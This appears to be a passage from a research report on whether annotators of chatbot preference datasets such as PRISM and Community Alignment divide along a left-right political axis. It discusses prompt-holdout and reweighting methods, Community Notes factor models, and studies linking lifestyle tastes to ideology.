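The offset measures how generous a person's scores are, and the slope measures how much they spread their scores out. Fitting both, and pulling uncertain estimates towards the average, reduced the error in predicted scores by 8.6 per cent. The offset alone reduced it by 7.5 per cent.

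Raj then tested whether the slopes and offsets varied with age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English. After correcting for the number of tests, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variance. It is unclear what "political orientation" means here, because PRISM didn't ask participants about party or ideology.

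Neither leniency nor a wider spread of scores changes which answer someone prefers, so these numbers aren't positions on a value axis. Raj's method therefore left the accuracy of predicted choices unchanged at 68.3 per cent. The results show that PRISM participants differ in stable ways, but mainly in how they use the rating scale.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a shared reward model on many subsets of the Community Alignment data and compared its predictions for choices it had and hadn't seen. On unseen choices, it did much worse for annotators who had no education beyond secondary school. Almost all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the difference could be due to education or recruitment. An axis fitted to these data could separate the two waves, and might correlate with politics if the waves differed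 politically.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that how well the reward model predicted choices in PRISM depended most on which language model had written each answer. Since participants saw answers from different selections from a pool of 21 models, an apparent personal preference could partly reflect which models they saw. Community Alignment largely avoids this problem because the same model wrote all the answers to a given message.

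### If no stable personal axis can be recovered

When the deviations don't improve predictions, it makes little sense to rank their axes. The software would still produce a leading axis, and a researcher could probably find a political interpretation for it. In these fits, no personal axis passes the prediction test for dominance, including left–right politics and the preference for prose or lists.

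This doesn't mean annotators agree. The population direction still mispredicts about a third of choices. Some of those choices may be random, and others may reflect stable but idiosyncratic preferences, which a few shared axes can't capture.

Researchers could still detect a difference between political groups, because averaging over many people doesn't require an accurate position for each one. Community Alignment's annotators reported their politics, so researchers could fit one population direction to those on the left and another to those on the right, then test whether each direction predicts its own group's choices better than the other direction does. If 17 per cent of the 200 annotators leaned right, as in the American pool, the right-leaning group would have 34 people and roughly 7,600 pairs. Running the same test for age, education and taste in formatting would show whether politics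 divides annotators more than these do.

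## What remains when politically contested prompts are held out?

If politically contested prompts produce the left–right axis, removing them should make it disappear. No published study appears to have tried this on PRISM or Community Alignment and reported which axis then comes first, so the evidence is indirect. The result also depends on how researchers choose the prompts to remove and what they compare the new axes with, which makes the test easy to get wrong.

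### Choosing the prompts to remove

A keyword list is the simplest way to find contested prompts. Andreou and Sirivianos used one to sort Community Notes into ten topics, and it matched only 21 per cent of their 2.33 million notes. The keywords were English, so they missed most notes about the same subjects in other languages. The method also assigned each note to the first topic it matched, so a note about Ukraine that mentioned a president counted as a note about elections.

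These flaws matter little for describing topics, which is how Andreou and Sirivianos used the list, but a holdout has to catch nearly all the political notes. Seven of their ten topics are politically contested, and together contain 16 per cent of all the notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated that 65 per cent of posts with proposed notes were political. If that share also holds for these notes, deleting the seven topics would leave about three quarters of the political notes in the data.

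A language model can classify prompts in many languages and recognise a political question that contains no obvious keyword. It may also flag too many prompts, as Zu's classifier probably did. For a holdout, removing too many prompts is usually a smaller problem than missing some, because it leaves less data, whereas the missed prompts can form a political axis by themselves.

The classifier should take only the prompt as input. If the input also includes the answers, the classifier may remove a request for outfit ideas because one answer recommends buying second-hand. The researchers are trying to detect that kind of politics in everyday requests.

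Researchers using PRISM would do better to remove contested topics from all three conversation types than to keep only the unguided conversations. Kirk and colleagues warn that conversation type doesn't map perfectly onto how subjective a prompt is. Some participants raised political topics such as climate change in unguided conversations, and dropping all the values-guided conversations would lose many harmless ones about relationships and job searches. After removing the contested topics, researchers could check whether the unguided conversations alone give the same answer.

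### Why not remove whatever divides the parties?

If annotators have reported their politics, researchers could compare liberals' and conservatives' average judgments of each prompt and remove the prompts with the largest gaps. The gap is a good measure of how contested a prompt is, but using it to choose the holdout would remove the left–right axis by construction.

To see why, put liberals at +1 and conservatives at −1 on the political axis, and rescale each prompt's judgments to a standard deviation of 1. Then:

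partisan gap = 2 × loading

If researchers drop every prompt with a gap above 0.3, they will find no left–right axis in the rest, whether or not politics influences everyday judgments. No remaining prompt has a loading above 0.15, so politics explains at most about 2 per cent (0.15²) of the variance in any remaining judgment. Suppose politics explains 4 per cent of the variance in every everyday judgment. The everyday loadings are then 0.2 and the gaps 0.4, so the researchers would drop all the everyday prompts too. With real data the gaps would vary and some prompts would remain, but only those that politics barely affects.

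Measuring the party gaps in a second group of annotators wouldn't solve this, because the gaps would still reflect the same loadings. Opinion polls can help if researchers use them to choose which whole topics to remove. If polls show that Democrats and Republicans disagree about abortion but not about cooking, researchers can remove every prompt about abortion and keep every prompt about cooking, including any on which annotators split by party.

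Selecting items by their loadings is more useful for finding what else divides people. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on their left–right axis, and sorted them by how strongly they divided raters on the second axis. Among those with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5 per cent of the notes that were least divisive on the second axis and 11.7 per cent of the most divisive. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, since raters in general also found them less helpful. Still, notes that barely divide raters on the left–right axis can divide them in another way.

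### Removing the prompts and refitting

The most direct test is to remove the contested prompts, fit the axes again and see which axis comes first. Because removing prompts of any kind weakens the axes, researchers also need a control in which they remove the same number of prompts at random. In the two-block example with 120 political and 80 everyday prompts, the comparison looks like this if politics affects only the political prompts.

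| Prompts kept | Political eigenvalue | Taste eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 36.7 | 8.9 |
| 80 at random (48 political, 32 everyday) | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| The 80 everyday prompts | no axis | 8.9 |

Random removal more than halves the political eigenvalue even though nobody's views have changed. Politics still comes first, so the change of order in the last row is due to the kind of prompts removed, not their number. With real data, researchers should repeat the random removal many times to see how much the result varies, and match the number of judgments removed, since contested items can attract more ratings than others.

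The fits with and without political prompts should be tested on the same held-out everyday judgments. If a left–right axis improves predictions even without the political prompts, politics affects everyday judgments. If it helps only when they are included, those prompts may just have made people's political positions easier to estimate. Researchers can check this by estimating positions from the political prompts and using them to predict only the everyday judgments.

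Holding out political prompts can show that an axis disappears only if the full data contained one. Eldagla and colleagues found no personal axis that improved predictions in PRISM or Community Alignment with all topics included. Refitting their model without politics and again finding nothing would reveal little about the cause. Researchers would first need a method that recovers stable differences between annotators from the full data.

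### Predicting the removed topics from the others

Researchers can also test the axes on the removed prompts. They fit the axes to everyday prompts and freeze each annotator's position. For each political item, they use half of the judgments to estimate a loading, then predict the other half from the frozen positions. If these positions predict no better than randomly shuffled ones, judgments of recipes and travel tips don't help predict how someone will judge answers on abortion.

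This test can detect weak political influences that are easy to overlook in a refit. If politics explained only 4 per cent of the variance in each everyday judgment, an annotator's judgments of 80 everyday prompts could predict about 24 per cent of the variance in a political judgment, compared with 30 per cent if we knew the annotator's political position exactly. Judgments of 20 everyday prompts could predict about 14 per cent. These figures assume that the researchers know the everyday prompts' loadings, which they would have to learn from many annotators.

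Even if annotators' judgments on everyday prompts predict their judgments on held-out political ones, the shared axis may not be political. Someone who dislikes hedging may prefer direct answers about both cooking and abortion. The axis would count as political only if annotators' positions on it also matched their self-reported politics. If politics and taste in style were separate traits correlated at 0.3, taste estimated from 80 everyday prompts would predict only about 2 per cent of the variance in a political judgment.

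The method works best when several people judge the same answers, as in Community Alignment, and would be harder to apply to PRISM.

### Reweighting to match ordinary use

Removing all the political prompts shows what divides people when nobody asks about politics. Some users do ask, so a developer may be more interested in the leading axis for a realistic mix of conversations, about 3 to 4 per cent of which are political.

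Reweighting can go wrong if researchers apply the weights while fitting the axes. For 120 political prompts to count as 3.5 per cent of a mix with 80 everyday ones, each political prompt would need a weight of about 0.024. The political eigenvalue would then fall from 36.7 to 0.9, no larger than the noise, and the fit could miss the political axis. It's better to fit the axes to all the data and apply the weights only when measuring how much each axis explains.

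The table compares this approach with the prediction test, again using invented numbers.

| Variance in each everyday judgment that politics explains | Variance in a political judgment predictable from 80 everyday ones | Variance that politics explains in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 4% | 24% | 5% |
| 15% | 28% | 16% |

Taste explains about 10 per cent of the variance in ordinary use in every row. In the middle row, everyday judgments predict a person's politics well, yet taste still explains twice as much of the variance as politics does. Evidence that politics affects everyday judgments therefore doesn't establish that it dominates them.

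Reweighting also can't show how annotators disagree about kinds of prompts that a dataset lacks. PRISM, for example, has few of the coding and office tasks that people bring to chatbots.

### Community Notes without COVID and Ukraine

In the closest worked example, Andreou and Sirivianos fitted models with up to three axes to 55.7 million ratings, keeping 2 per cent as test data. The table shows the root mean squared error on a scale where 0 means a rater found a note unhelpful and 1 means helpful.

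| Number of axes | Error on test data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The first axis reduced the error by 18 per cent. The second reduced it by about a quarter as much, and the third by almost nothing. The second axis also reduced the error in all five other random splits of the data.

Andreou and Sirivianos came to distrust shares of variance after a test on scrambled ratings, which kept the same pairs of raters and notes but shuffled the rating values at random. Two axes fitted to the scrambled ratings split the variance 50/50 but did not improve predictions. Two axes fitted to the real ratings, in the larger set used for the main fit, split it only slightly less evenly, 57/43.

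The next table gives the average absolute loading on the first, left–right axis for notes on some of the topics.

| Topic | Average size of first-axis loading |
|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.530 |
| Elections | 0.495 |
| Climate | 0.483 |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.438 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.307 |
| Scams and fraud | 0.267 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.253 |

The average loading of notes about scams is close to zero because positive and negative loadings cancel out. The average absolute loading is about half that of notes about immigration. Politics may affect how people judge notes about fraud, but two other things could also explain this result. Random error in the estimates makes the average absolute loading positive even if every true loading is zero. The keywords for this topic also included "fake" and "hoax", which would match some political rumours.

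Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the second axis was more than a label for certain topics by removing COVID and Ukraine, the two topics with the most extreme average positions on it. They learned raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings of notes on the other eight topics and kept those positions fixed. They then used half of the ratings on each removed topic to estimate the notes' loadings, and predicted the other half.

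| Removed topic | Error with no axes | Error with one axis | Error with two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

For both topics, the second axis reduced the error more than the first did. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the second-axis positions among raters, the improvement disappeared. This is strong evidence that raters have at least two stable viewpoints that carry over from one topic to another.

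This holdout doesn't show what happens to a left–right axis without politics, because most of the political content remained. About 69 per cent of the notes on the remaining eight topics were about elections, Israel and Gaza, immigration, climate or guns. The researchers removed the topics strongest on the second axis, but testing the left–right axis would require removing those strongest on the first.

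It is also unclear which second axis carried over. In the model without COVID and Ukraine, the first axis correlated at 0.63 with the original left–right axis. The second correlated only weakly with both the original left–right axis and the one that Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions, at 0.26 in each case, ignoring the sign. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the surviving axis is institutional trust. They also can't rule out that it partly reflects how lenient raters are or how extreme their politics are, since both would also carry over between topics.

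The same method could test the left–right axis directly. Researchers could learn raters' positions from the roughly 127,000 notes about scams, cryptocurrency and AI, then use them to predict ratings of notes about immigration and elections. They would need a better filter than the keyword list to keep political rumours out of the first group. If the prediction worked and the positions matched an outside measure of ideology, left–right differences among raters would extend well beyond the topics people normally call political.

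Results from Community Notes might not apply to chatbots. Community Notes raters judge whether a fact-check is helpful, and the fact-check often makes their own side look wrong. Chatbot annotators usually choose between answers written to please them, so politics may have less influence on their choices.

### PRISM's rankings with and without controversy

PRISM allows a cruder comparison. Kirk and colleagues ranked its 21 language models separately for each type of conversation, using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type. To turn ratings into rankings, they imagined someone who repeatedly considers a random rival to their current model and switches with a probability equal to the rival's win rate. A model ranks higher the more time this person would spend at it in the long run.

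The model zephyr-7b did well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. The mix of prompts therefore changes which models people appear to prefer.

Refusals are a likely reason. When a participant asked whether Donald Trump should go to jail, claude-2 and a newer version of it both replied that they had no personal opinion, and the participant scored them 33 and 32 out of 100. In a regression by Kirk and colleagues, refusal phrases lowered a response's score by 9 points after accounting for length, formatting and a few other features, although all of these together explained only 6 per cent of the variance in scores. They also found that when at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73 per cent of the time. This shows little by itself, because choosing at random among four answers, one of them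 a refusal, would avoid the refusal 75 per cent of the time.

The rankings describe average preferences, so they can change even if annotators don't disagree. If everyone dislikes refusals equally, and claude-2 refuses mainly on controversial subjects, it will rank lower on those subjects even without a left–right axis. Comparing the change in rankings among liberals with the change among conservatives would be more informative, but PRISM didn't record party or ideology. HUMAINE did, and politics shifted its model rankings less than age did, but its participants seldom discussed contested subjects.

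Researchers have also tested whether PRISM's neutral conversations contain traces of political opinion. They trained a separate copy of a small language model for each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), using about 600 pairs of answers from that country's unguided conversations. They had each copy answer the survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA. No copy matched opinion in its own country reliably better than opinion in the other three.

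This null result is weak evidence that everyday preferences are separate from politics. Differences between countries are not the same as left–right differences within a country, and a few hundred pairs may be too few to change a model's opinions. A more direct test would be to predict how the same participants judged answers in their own controversy-guided conversations.

### Does politics reach everyday tastes?

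Research on lifestyles gives the strongest reason to expect a political axis among everyday prompts. In *Why do liberals drink lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) searched almost four decades of the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, for links between ideology and tastes. Liberals were more likely to read horoscopes and enjoy jazz, blues and reggae, while conservatives preferred country and gospel and more often thought that a child could make modern art. Much of this pattern remained after accounting for age, education and other background characteristics.

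DellaPosta and colleagues count 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations, but in a large survey even a tiny correlation can be significant. With 1,500 respondents, a correlation of about 0.05 is enough, and it explains only 0.25 per cent of the variance.

The sizes of these links matter more for a value axis. In *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, Mutz and Rao (2018) tested the stereotype that liberals drink lattes by asking about 1,050 American coffee drinkers what they would order in a coffee shop in the morning. Sixteen per cent of liberals chose a latte, compared with 9 per cent of conservatives. In a sample with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, ideology would explain about 1 per cent of the variance in who orders a latte.

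Mutz and Rao then tested possible explanations for the link between ideology and lattes. Accounting for income, gender or the number of nearby Starbucks branches did not weaken it, but accounting for nationalism, measured by questions such as whether American culture is superior to others, reduced the coefficient for liberalism from 0.08 to 0.01. They suggest that some conservatives avoid lattes because the name sounds foreign. The preference is still political, since nationalism is a political attitude. If they are right, an answer that used a foreign word for an ordinary product could divide annotators slightly by politics.

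Praet, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *What's Not to Like?*, compared many tastes by linking survey answers from 1,230 Americans to the Facebook pages they had liked. They analysed the 5,155 pages with at least 30 likes in the sample and calculated Cramér's V for each. V is 0 if liberals, moderates and conservatives are equally likely to like the page, and 1 if ideology perfectly separates those who like it from those who don't. Squaring V gives the approximate share of the variance in likes that ideology explains.

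| Type of page | Average Cramér's V | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.22 | 4.8% |
| Partisan news | 0.18 | 3.2% |
| Identity and religion | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| Sports | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Food and drink | 0.04 | 0.2% |

The lowest values may not reflect any real relationship, because with about a thousand people who reported an ideology, chance alone would produce an average V of about 0.04. Praet and colleagues also measured how much liberals and conservatives overlapped in the political leanings of the pages they liked. On their scale, where 1 means complete overlap, political pages scored 0.15 and lifestyle pages 0.75. Their analysis covers only fairly popular pages, so it could miss niche tastes that are more political.

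These effects are much smaller than the 4 per cent in the two-block example. If politics explained 1 per cent of each everyday judgment, as with lattes, its eigenvalue after removing the political prompts would be about 1.7, compared with 8.9 for taste. Even so, combining many weak links may make it fairly easy to guess someone's politics from their tastes. In the same example, an estimate based on judgments of 80 everyday prompts would correlate at about 0.69 with an annotator's political position.

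In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) measure the distance between groups in this way, by how well someone's group can be inferred from their habits and opinions. They report that liberals and conservatives have moved further apart in their social attitudes over four decades, but report no similar growth in the distance between the two groups' media diets, consumer behaviour or use of time.

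### Politics or demographics?

*Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (Ruch, Zhang and Macy, 2022) found much more extreme differences than the latte paper, which Macy also co-wrote. It used Facebook's advertising data to score 14,579 interests. Counting only liberal and conservative followers, the scores ran from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). Several Black musicians scored below −0.97.

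Such scores describe only an interest's followers, whereas Cramér's V also counts people who don't follow it. Suppose a population is split evenly between liberals and conservatives, 1 per cent of people follow a singer, and three quarters of those followers are liberal. Then 1.5 per cent of liberals and 0.5 per cent of conservatives follow the singer. The score is −0.5, which looks highly political, but ideology explains only about 0.25 per cent of the variance in who follows the singer.

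Ruch and colleagues argue that the most extreme scores come from demographics. Black Americans tend to be liberal and are more likely to follow Black musicians, so the musicians appear liberal. After the researchers adjusted for race and ethnicity, Planned Parenthood and the comedian John Oliver replaced these musicians among the most liberal interests. The adjustment moved scores towards the centre, but no group of interests became politically neutral. The researchers could adjust for only one characteristic at a time, and adjusting for several together might have reduced the differences further.

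If an axis learned from everyday prompts correlated with both ideology and age, it might be a generational difference in style that happens to separate political camps. Before calling the axis political, researchers should test whether it still matches ideology among annotators of similar age, education and ethnicity. This matters less to a developer who only wants to predict preferences.

Social influence can also give a taste a political meaning by accident. DellaPosta and colleagues simulated people who mixed mainly with others like themselves and copied some of their opinions. Even very small initial links between opinions and background grew into large divisions. Ruch and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which liberals and conservatives gave opinions on the same issues in eight separate online groups, where they could see earlier answers. An issue could become liberal in one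 group and conservative in another, depending on who had answered first. The political meaning of an everyday preference may therefore differ between countries and change over time.

Politics may also influence liberals' and conservatives' tastes to different degrees. In *The Polarization of Popular Culture*, Rawlings and Childress (2024) found that conservatives like a much narrower range of popular culture than liberals do, and that conservatives' tastes seem more directly rooted in ideology. If this applies to AI responses, a left–right axis could predict conservatives' everyday judgments better than liberals', and an average across all annotators would hide the difference.

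Most of these studies measure which subjects and products people like, whereas annotators compare two answers to the same request. In PRISM, where participants chose their own subjects, lifestyle differences could affect the prompts more than the judgments. These differences should affect judgments mainly when one answer introduces something with a political association. Religion may be the best example. On Facebook, pages about identity and religion were about twice as politically divided as pages about music, and in Community Alignment, spiritual reflection was the feature on which political groups differed most clearly.
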